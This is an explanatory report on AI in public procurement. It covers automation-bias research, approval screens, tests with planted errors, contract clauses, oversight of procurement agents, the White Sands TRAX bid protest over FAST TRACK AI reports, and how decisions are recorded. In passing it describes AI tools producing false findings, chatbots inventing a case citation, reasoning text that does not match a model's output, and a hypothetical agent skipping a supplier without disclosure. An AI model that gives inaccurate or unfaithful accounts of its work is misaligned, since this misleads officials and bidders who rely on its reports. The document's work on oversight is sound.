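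| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 76.3% |

Even the weakest chatbots helped caseworkers on average. With the best ones, caseworkers would have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion, but they scored about 20 percentage points lower by using their own judgement. On the hardest questions, accuracy rose from 22% to only 65% even when every suggestion was correct.

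Wrong suggestions did the most harm on the questions that the control group found easiest, where they cut accuracy by two-thirds. If 75 out of 100 caseworkers could answer such a question unaided, only about 25 would get it right after seeing a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers also rejected good advice on hard questions.

The caseworkers did not work for the government, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. An official who can open the bid has a better chance of catching an error. Thirty-seven percent of the caseworkers failed an attention check, but Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the results because caseworkers also have many demands on their attention at work.

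In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), Magesh, Martin and colleagues tested a language model with the Colorado officials who decide unemployment benefit claims. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the official has to question the worker, the employer or both. The tool suggested topics and drafted questions, which the official could edit or delete. In a randomised trial on real past cases, staff from the state's quality assurance team judged the results.

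The officials rated the tool highly, and the questions were much better than those in the old case files. But officials who worked without the tool in the same trial did just as well and were just as fast. They must also have improved on the old files, perhaps because people take more care in a trial. A city that compares a new tool only with its archive, or only asks staff whether they like it, could easily credit the tool with an improvement it didn't cause. The tool may still have made different officials' work more consistent.

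The benefit can also depend on the task. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland. On written answers about documents, participants with generative AI scored 17% higher than the control group. On a data analysis task, they scored 12% lower and saved no significant time. AI might therefore help a board read a maintenance plan but make it worse at comparing tables of prices.

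### When people catch the errors

Training and a stake in the result may make people better reviewers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 US Army cadets at West Point a target identification task. Each cadet answered, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm than 702 members of the public in nine countries who were of similar age and education.

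West Point teaches cadets about AI and about decisions with serious consequences. The researchers think this explains the difference, but they can't prove it. The cadets were also volunteers, and only 45% of those invited completed the survey.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar pattern in earlier research. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias, and four did not. Five of the nine used online gig workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. The four that found no automation bias all tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs. Officials who sign contracts are more like the experts, but 120 approvals a day would give them a reason to hurry, as the gig workers had.

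Better tools can make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with tools that were always highly accurate than with tools whose accuracy varied. An official who has seen 500 correct recommendations has little reason to open the next bid, so a city should not assume that reviewers will stay as careful as they were in the first month.

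People can also reject correct output. Kahn and colleagues recount how the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. A city that trains its officials only to distrust the tool could make worse contract awards.

### Designing the approval

The simplest improvement is to make refusing as easy as agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. In a bid-evaluation tool, an official should be able to reject one finding and see the new totals without reopening the whole file. The city pays for this once, when it builds or buys the software.

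Approvers also need the power to stop an award, with no limit on how often they use it. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model such a limit with a person who handles T cases and may override the standard recommendation at most K times. They show mathematically that the best strategy is to override only if the gain is at least as large as the value of saving that override for later.

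If an official has two cases and one override, saving the override for the second case is worth the average loss it would prevent there. Suppose half of a tool's recommendations are correct and the other half contain mistakes that cost 20,000 euros on average. Saving the override is then worth 0.5 × 20,000 = 10,000 euros, so the official should let a 9,000-euro mistake in the first case go through. If every amount were ten times larger, saving the override would also be worth ten times as much, and the official would override equally often. An office that limits refusals therefore can't count on officials to refuse more often just because the contracts are bigger.

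Few offices set an official limit on refusals, but a manager who complains about the third one in a week has much the same effect. Pokharel and colleagues also studied records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers departed from the usual assignments more often when places in scarce housing had just become free, and most often on Mondays and early in the financial year. This fits the idea that people ration their overrides, but staffing and intake schedules could explain the timing. The researchers also had to infer the usual assignment rule from the data.

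Stopping an award delays the new contract, so the city might have to extend its old cleaning contract by a month while the board checks a finding. If the fault could affect other awards, the approver should be able to pause the tool as well.

Officials could also score the bids before seeing the tool's scores, which takes more work but lets them form an opinion before the tool can influence it. In the Portuguese funding programme, reviewers who had the AI summaries apparently kept them almost word for word. Everyone in the West Point experiment answered before seeing the advice, which may have made bad advice easier to resist. But the experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so Kahn and colleagues could not measure the effect.

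Evaluators who score first must read the bids in full, so the tool no longer saves them that time. Reading three 60-page plans at two minutes a page takes each evaluator six hours. A city could limit this time by using the method only for the criterion with the most weight, or only when the leading bids are close. It should keep the first scores so it can check how often evaluators changed their minds after seeing the tool's marks, and in which direction.

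Showing the passage behind each finding takes less work and makes most claims quick to check. An explanation in the tool's own words is less useful because it can be just as wrong as the finding. When the finding is that something is missing, there is no passage to show, so the tool should list the places it searched and the closest passages it found.

Many offices require a written reason only for a refusal, which makes approval easier. Requiring a reason for approval too removes that advantage. But if each reason takes two minutes to write, an official with three minutes per award has one minute left to read. Officials may also paste the same sentence into every form, though asking which page they checked and which finding they doubted most would make that harder. A city should test this rule before relying on it, because it could easily add paperwork without getting officials to check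 more.

A second reviewer can show how many errors the first official misses. Suppose the second reviewer checks one award in 20, chosen at random, without seeing the first official's decision. That is six awards a day, or two hours of work at 20 minutes each. If the second reviewer finds nine wrong awards among 300 approved awards they check, about 3% of all approvals were probably wrong, or 180 in 6,000. The true number is probably higher, because the second reviewer will miss some errors too.

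### Testing approvers with planted errors

An office can't tell from ordinary cases what share of errors an approver catches, because nobody knows about the errors that everyone missed. It can estimate that share by planting errors. Airports use the same method when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage.

The office can take bids from finished competitions, change the companies' names and put a known mistake into the tool's output. The mistake might be an invented weakness, a misread price or an overlooked expired certificate. These cases go into the approver's normal queue, and the software blocks them from producing a letter or a contract. Approvers should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests.

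Suppose an approver catches 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%. With so few cases, chance has a large effect on the result. One standard way to calculate a 95% interval is Wilson's formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught (0.6), n is the number of planted errors (20) and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the approver might catch fewer than half of all such errors or more than three-quarters. A colleague who catches 16 of 20 has an interval of 58% to 92%. The intervals overlap so much that the city can't safely say which approver is better.

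Pooling the results gives a more precise estimate of the office's overall catch rate. If ten approvers together catch 120 of 200 planted errors, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%, though it should be somewhat wider if some approvers are much better than others.

The city also has to count how often approvers refuse correct recommendations, because someone who refused everything would catch every error. Suppose 2% of the tool's recommendations are wrong, and an approver catches 60% of those but also refuses 10% of the correct ones. In 1,000 recommendations, this approver stops 12 wrong ones and 98 correct ones. That may be acceptable if a colleague can clear the 98 quickly.

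Errors planted to test officials should be rare. If one case in five contains a mistake, officials will check more carefully than usual, and the test will overstate their performance. Spreading 20 planted errors over 1,000 ordinary cases would be more realistic.

The total can also hide differences between types of error. If the 12 errors caught include nine of the ten invented weaknesses but only three of the ten expired certificates, more training is probably the wrong remedy. A fixed rule could check the dates so that the official doesn't have to. It is more useful to improve the screen and the workload based on these results than to punish individuals, who would soon learn to refuse anything that looked like a test.

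### Writing the controls into the specification

A supplier will decide how the approval screen works unless the public body specifies it. In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (June 2026) proposed a taxonomy for specifying such requirements, with five dimensions of how people and AI systems interact. They turn an ethical principle into a requirement for the interaction, and then into a contract clause. For example, transparency becomes a requirement for explanations that users can understand, and the contract makes these explanations a mandatory function that users test in realistic scenarios.

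A city buying a bid-evaluation tool could use the five dimensions like this:

| Dimension | Clause the city could write | Test before acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | Every finding links to an award criterion and a passage, or to a list of places searched | Officials trace 50 findings to the bids |
| Human oversight and control | Refusing takes no more steps than agreeing, and an approver can stop an award | Officials do both on ten old cases |
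| User competence and cognitive load | Each approver receives at most 12 awards a day | An official tries to open a thirteenth |
| Accountability and traceability | The tool keeps its original output and every human change | An auditor reconstructs one award |
| Adaptivity and behavioural predictability | The supplier may not change the model without the city's consent | The city reruns old cases after a trial update |

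The limit of 12 awards a day per official allows half an hour for each award, but it also means that 120 awards a day need ten officials. The city should know this before it compares the price of the tool with the staff time it might save.

Abbasi and colleagues distinguish between minimum requirements, criteria for comparing suppliers, and conditions for accepting the finished system. Planted errors could be used to compare suppliers. The same officials would try each supplier's screen on different sets of similar cases, and the supplier whose screen helped them catch more errors would get more points. This is fairer than requiring a fixed catch rate, which would depend partly on the city's staff.

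Abbasi and colleagues' sample clause for a public case-handling system requires that a person can override every AI recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. A tool could meet that clause even if users had to go through five menus to reach the override button. They warn that poor design or time pressure can make a control unusable in practice. Clauses therefore need numerical requirements, such as a maximum number of steps, which the taxonomy doesn't supply.

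The taxonomy covers the whole life of a system, from the first needs assessment to monitoring after launch. It is based on existing literature and has not yet been tested, so there is no evidence yet that public bodies that use it get better oversight. For now it is most useful as a list of subjects that a specification should cover.

### Agents that act in many steps

A clause about one recommendation and one approval doesn't fit an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps. Suppose a city uses an agent to replace a broken heating pump. The agent searches for suppliers, requests quotes, compares the replies and drafts an order. An official who sees only the order won't know that the agent skipped the cheapest supplier because its website failed to load.

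Small errors also add up. If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the purchase without a mistake only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). An official could not realistically check every step, because 120 purchases a day would mean 2,400 approvals, with nine seconds for each.

*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) examines whether public bodies are ready to supervise AI agents, using interviews with six officials from German federal, state and municipal agencies. In these agencies, separate units for matters such as data protection and cybersecurity approve a project when something changes, such as the kind of data it uses, but they generally don't monitor it after approval. That works better for software that stays the same than for an agent that chooses new actions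 every day.

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments that use agents must supervise them continuously, while central units keep a role in testing and audits. But their interviewees said that employees outside digital units tend to have heavy workloads and few digital skills, and that they see overseeing imperfect tools as a burden. If a department gives its buyers this duty without extra time, they will have the same problem as the official with three minutes per award.

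The researchers also recommend designing supervision screens with the non-technical staff who will use them, and keeping technical monitoring separate. A buyer needs to read "did not contact supplier C because its website failed", while an engineer needs the error code. An agent should hand the task to a person when it can't access information about part of the process, for example because the stock records are on paper.

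These suggestions are sensible, but the evidence for them is thin. All six interviewees came from a course on AI in the public sector that one of the researchers coordinated, and they mainly described how their agencies oversee existing digital projects. The interviews did not test whether continuous supervision catches more of an agent's errors.

A practical compromise is for the agent to pause before the steps that are hardest to undo, such as excluding a supplier, sending a request for quotes or placing the order. The system would log everything else, and a second reviewer would check a random sample of purchases from the first search to the order. Three pauses in each of 120 purchases would still require 360 approvals, leaving one minute for each. The city would need more approvers, or a spending limit below which the agent can order without approval.

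## Recording and defending an award made with AI

If evaluators used AI and a losing company files a bid protest, the contracting authority has to know what the tool produced, who saw it and what they did with it. The US government's answers to these questions changed during a dispute over support services at White Sands Missile Range, an Army test site in New Mexico.

### The White Sands contract

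The Army requested bids in May 2025 and received three. Technical merit mattered most, and price mattered much less than the other criteria combined. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) gives the results for TRAX and for the winner, Southwest Range Services, which already held the contract:

| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Management and staffing | Outstanding (1 significant strength, 2 strengths) | Outstanding (2 significant strengths, 4 strengths) |
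| Continuity of operations | Good (2 strengths, 1 weakness) | Outstanding (3 significant strengths) |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
| Small business participation | Outstanding | Outstanding |
| Price | $420.0 million | $449.4 million |

The deciding official concluded that Southwest Range's technical advantages justified paying $29.4 million more.

TRAX's one weakness concerned its plan for reassigning the current staff, which the evaluation board thought TRAX would do by mirroring the range's own organisational structure. TRAX protested that its bid mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section, and the Army conceded that the weakness was a mistake. By then the deciding official had repeated the mistake from the board's report in the written comparison of the bids. Either nobody had checked it against the bid, or whoever did missed the mistake.

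GAO nevertheless denied the protest on 14 May 2026. The deciding official had listed the weakness but had not mentioned it when explaining why Southwest Range was better. The weakness also fell under the less important of the two technical criteria. GAO therefore found that the mistake had not hurt TRAX's chances. Its decision does not mention AI.

In July, TRAX sued in the US Court of Federal Claims, which also hears challenges to federal awards. According to Federal News Network, TRAX alleged in its complaint that the weakness was a "classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the board had checked. The Army denied that the deciding official had used AI but, by TRAX's account, would not say whether the board had.

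TRAX also complained that it could not tell whether a person or a tool had identified Southwest Range's strengths. This was potentially more serious than the false weakness because the deciding official had used those strengths to justify the higher price.

### What the court found

National Law Review's *Government Use of AI to Evaluate Proposals Comes Under Scrutiny* describes the court's ruling, publicly reissued on 22 September 2026. During the competition, an Army analyst tested an AI platform called FAST TRACK on all three bids to see whether it would be useful for later purchases. The government first told the court that the board had seen only one of the resulting reports and found it unusable. Later declarations disclosed that the contracting officer and two board members had also received the reports on TRAX and Southwest Range.

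The government argued that the reports should stay out of the court record because nobody had used them to make the decision. The court included them because they assessed the actual bids, the analyst had probably produced them during the evaluation, and officials had received them. It held that the agency's consideration of the reports was enough to make them part of the record, even if the agency hadn't relied on them.

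The government had also said that the analyst ran the tool only after the board had finished. The court doubted this because several passages in the board's evaluation of the third bidder matched the AI report almost sentence for sentence.

TRAX still lost because the board's evaluations of TRAX and Southwest Range had little in common with the AI reports, and TRAX could not trace any error to AI. The copied passages did not help TRAX because they concerned another company's bid. The court said "more is needed" to establish improper reliance, according to National Law Review's *The AI Paper Trail*.

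The ruling makes TRAX's explanation of the weakness less likely. If FAST TRACK's report on TRAX had contained the claim about mirroring, TRAX could have pointed to it. A person may have misread the bid, although an evaluator could also have used another tool.

One entry in the decision record would have settled the matter by showing which person or tool first wrote the sentence about mirroring, when, and which page of the bid it was based on. Without that entry, TRAX had to guess where the weakness came from, and the court had to compare texts to work out when the board had seen the AI reports.

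Because the government's account kept changing, the court ordered it on 5 October to provide more information about its declarations. Three days later, Lyskawa (2026) reported in *Gov't Attys Could Face Sanctions Over AI Use Omissions* that a judge of the same court had ordered four government attorneys to explain why they should not face sanctions for misrepresenting the Army's use of AI to evaluate bids. This is almost certainly the same case. A log of who had opened each report would have let the attorneys check their statements before making them.

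### Errors without a remedy

To win a protest in the United States, a company must show competitive prejudice, meaning that it would have had a substantial chance of winning without the agency's mistake. The test is sensible because repeating a competition is expensive for everyone, including the winner, and achieves little if the result would have been the same.

Prejudice is easy to check when a city has published a scoring formula. In the school maintenance example, X beat Y by 88.0 points to 87.3. Suppose a tool wrongly reported that Y had no plan for staff absences, and the board took off one quality mark out of 100. Correcting the mark would raise Y's total to 87.9, so X would still win. If the board had taken off two marks, the correction would raise Y's total to 88.5, so Y should have won.

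The Army used no such formula, so GAO had to look for signs of prejudice in the deciding official's written reasons. Washington Technology reported that TRAX argued in its lawsuit that removing the weakness might have changed the decision, given the $29.4 million price difference. GAO's conclusion is still reasonable, because Southwest Range had far more strengths even if the weakness is disregarded. But the weakness may have contributed to TRAX's lower rating for continuity of operations, and it could have influenced the official without appearing in the written reasons.

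This way of testing for prejudice works less well if AI drafts the reasons, because the draft may leave out a weakness that influenced the official. A review body would then be trying to judge the effect of an error from a text that the official approved but did not write. To prevent this, deciding officials should write down their main reasons before they see a draft.

A company can lose a protest even after proving that the evaluation was flawed. According to Setty's *Judge Rejects Protest Over $152M Military Scrap Sale* (2026), the Court of Federal Claims found in December 2026 that the Defense Logistics Agency had evaluated offers for its surplus electronic scrap irrationally, but denied the protest because the company had not shown prejudice.

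The danger with AI is that small errors will keep recurring. Suppose a tool wrongly reports a minor weakness in one bid out of ten, and most of these errors are too small to change the winner. Most protests about them would fail, and no review body would order the agency to fix the tool. An agency that concedes an error should therefore find its source, even if the agency wins the case. If the source was a tool, the agency should check the other bids the tool evaluated.

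### A similar mistake with no AI alleged

In January 2026, GAO upheld two protests over an order worth about $815 million for intelligence analysis. Neither protester alleged that the evaluators had used AI. GAO's *Amentum Technology Inc.; SOS International LLC* (2026) explains that the bidders presented their technical proposals orally and that the buyer, the Defense Intelligence Agency, recorded the presentations.

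The evaluators marked SOS International down for citing an obsolete computer network in its answer to a question about video systems. GAO listened to the roughly four-and-a-half-minute answer and heard no mention of the network. The company had mentioned it once, in answer to a different question. The evaluators also criticised Amentum for not proposing to improve the existing staff's skills as part of its training, although Amentum uses the word "upskilling" in that context in the recording.

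In both the network mistake and the one at White Sands, the evaluators apparently took something a bidder had mentioned in one place and attached it to another. TRAX thought this was typical of AI, but people can easily make the same mistake, so the form of an error is poor evidence of whether a person or AI made it.

The two companies did better than TRAX because the deciding official had used the disputed findings to choose the winner. The official had written that SOS International's reference to the old network reduced confidence in the company. GAO could not tell who would have won without the mistakes, and it resolves such doubts in the protester's favour. It recommended that the agency re-evaluate the bids, make a new decision and pay the companies' protest costs.

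In its protest against the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, Salient CRGT alleged that AI had replaced human evaluators, but it later abandoned that allegation. GAO denied the protest on 5 January 2026, according to GAO's docket page, *Salient CRGT, Inc. (HS002125QE008)* (2026). It remains unclear whether the evaluators used AI. Salient had no equivalent of the audio recording that SOS International could use to disprove a finding.

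### What to put in the decision record

A decision record should let someone who was not there follow each finding from the bid to the award. The White Sands dispute is a useful guide to what it needs:

| Entry | What to keep | Question it would have answered at White Sands |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Name, model version, settings and instructions | Did the board use any tool besides FAST TRACK? |
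| Inputs | The exact files and criteria the tool received | Did the tool have the complete bids? |
| Outputs | Every report, unedited, with the time | Had the board finished when the analyst ran the tool? |
| Access | Who opened each report, and when | Which board members saw the AI reports? |
| Human changes | Who or what first wrote each finding, and every later edit | Where did the claim about mirroring come from? |
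| Reasons | The criterion and passage behind each finding | Did TRAX's bid support the weakness? |
| Names | Who checked each finding, and who approved the award | Who should have noticed the mistake? |

An entry for the supposedly missing absence plan in Y's bid might read: "Weakness 14, no plan for staff absences. Written by the tool at 10.12 on 3 March. Searched pages 1 to 180. Accepted by evaluator 2 at 10.14." The plan is on page 212, so the entry shows that the tool received an incomplete file and that the evaluator accepted the finding within two minutes without noticing the error.

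Authorities need to keep the original AI outputs because they may not be able to recreate them. A language model can give a different answer to the same question, and the supplier may have withdrawn the version the board used. Authorities also need to keep the records after the first protest is decided. TRAX sued more than two months after it lost at GAO, so an agency that deleted its files after GAO ruled would have had none to show the court.

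Many models can display intermediate reasoning. An agency can keep this text in the record with the model's other outputs, but it can't replace an evaluator's own reasons for a mark. PubK's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* warns that, according to research, such text doesn't necessarily relate to the model's final output.

PubK predicts that the first protest to succeed over AI evaluation will probably do so because the agency failed to document its decision. That seems plausible, because agencies already lose cases for this reason. *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* (Perry, 2026) reports that the Court of Federal Claims blocked an Army order in January 2026 because the technical evaluation did not explain enough for a court to review it. A protester in such a case does not have to prove where an error came from.

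A full record gives losing bidders more to attack, but it also helps an agency that has done its work properly. If the log shows that evaluators deleted six of a tool's 40 findings and rewrote ten others, the agency has good evidence that people reviewed the findings. A log with no changes would be harder to defend, so the agency should check for this before a bidder does.

The log covers only tools that the agency controls, so it won't show whether an evaluator pasted a bid into a private chatbot. Each evaluator should therefore also sign a statement listing every tool they used. At White Sands, the government's first account of who had seen the AI reports was wrong, so an agency should check these statements against its logs before submitting them to a court.

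### Promises that bidders cannot check

US Special Operations Command promises that its staff will make every final judgement, but a tool could still first propose every strength and weakness of a bid. In its request for bids, the command says it "may employ" AI, so bidders can't tell whether a tool will process their bids. It also mentions "appropriate safeguards" without explaining them, as Burr & Forman point out.

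A losing bidder would struggle to check this promise. It could ask in its debriefing how the board used AI, but it would have to trust the answer because the command says it does not save the tool's reports. The Court of Federal Claims found the copied passages at White Sands by comparing texts, but without those reports a court could not compare the board's text with the tool's.

The Army had to hand over its AI reports because it had kept them, so an agency that saves nothing could be better off. According to National Law Review, the White Sands ruling does not require agencies to preserve every AI analysis. An agency without records runs some risk, since a review body may find its conclusions unsupported. But if the board's own report gives a reason for each rating, the missing AI reports may never hurt the agency. The FAR Council could remove the incentive to discard records by requiring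 agencies to keep all AI output about a bid until the time for protests and lawsuits has passed.

Bidders could check a more specific promise. For example, a city could state that a named tool will find the passages relevant to each criterion and will not propose marks. It could also promise to keep every output for two years, and to give each bidder the outputs about its own bid and the names of the evaluators who checked them. The bidder could then compare these records with its bid and the board's report.

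More bidders will probably need such assurances. In February 2026, the Army expected to fund two AI tools for choosing suppliers, according to DVIDS's *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery*. The official in charge said, "We're not removing humans from the loop." Humans were also in the loop at White Sands, where the evaluation board apparently copied whole passages from an AI report.

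### How much to disclose

Agencies have reasons to withhold some information, such as the risk that companies will tailor their bids to the tool. The lawyer Alan Chvotkin told Federal News Network that disclosure probably wouldn't affect bids much, but that it might.

If an agency tells companies that software will look for missing certificates, nobody gains an unfair advantage, and companies may label their files more clearly. Publishing the tool's full instructions is riskier, because a company could test drafts on the same model until it got the result it wanted. But companies can already do something similar with the published criteria and an ordinary chatbot, so secrecy offers limited protection. It is safer to have people check the tool's findings, and to give the instructions to the review body if a bidder protests.

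Confidentiality is a stronger reason for caution, because an AI report on a rival's bid may reveal the rival's prices and methods. Review bodies already handle this problem with ordinary evaluation reports. GAO can issue a protective order, which limits who may see sensitive documents, and then publish its decision with some details removed. In the Amentum decision, for instance, GAO deleted parts of the descriptions of the companies' training programmes.

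AI reports could go through the same process, but it works best for companies that can afford outside lawyers, because a company that represents itself generally cannot see documents under a protective order. The city can help by having the tool write a separate report on each bid. A small cleaning company could then receive the full report on its own bid without learning anything about its competitors.

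Before the deadline, bidders need to know which steps will use AI so that they can ask questions or object. After the award, they need facts about their own case. National Law Review suggests asking in the debriefing whether the agency generated AI reports on the bid, when, and who received them. The Army could have answered all three questions in a few lines. Answering them before the lawsuit might have spared TRAX an argument it couldn't prove and the government a dispute over its own statements.

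### When the review body uses AI

A review body could use AI to help decide a protest. In *Analysing the potential pitfalls of “AI-judication” in Public Procurement*, the Maltese lawyers Paris and Esmail argue that this could make an appeal pointless. If the review body runs the same software and settings used for the award, it should expect the same result, including any original error. If it uses different software or data, it has to explain why the second system should overrule the first.

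Leaving the appeal to a person avoids both problems, but Paris and Esmail argue that if the authority bought the software to remove human bias, it would be returning the final decision to the people whose bias it distrusted. If the software could overrule the person, they add, decisions would depend on an absent programmer with no interest in the case.

Their first objection is the strongest. If a company won its appeal because a language model gave a different answer the second time, it would simply have been lucky. Switching to another model doesn't guarantee an independent answer, because different models can make the same mistake. Burr & Forman's *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation* describes five cases in the Court of Federal Claims in which people without lawyers misused generative AI. In two of the cases, they cited the same non-existent decision, *Tucker v. United States*. The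 court suggested that two AI programs might each have invented the name from the Tucker Act, the law that gives the court its jurisdiction.

A review body has the last word because the law gives it that power, whether or not it is better at scoring bids. Its job also differs from the evaluators' job. GAO tests whether an evaluation was reasonable instead of scoring the bids again, so it can look at evidence the evaluators ignored or misread.

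AI could help with that job without repeating the evaluation. For instance, it could list every passage in TRAX's bid that mentions mirroring, or find the point in a recording where a company mentions a network. A person could check each result in a minute or two. The review body should tell both sides which tool it used and let them correct the results, as a contracting authority should.

It should also work from the original bid, not the authority's AI summary. If the city's tool missed Y's absence plan because its copy of the bid ended at page 180, a second tool with the same copy will miss it too. Someone at the review body has to ask Y where the plan is and check page 212 of the original bid.
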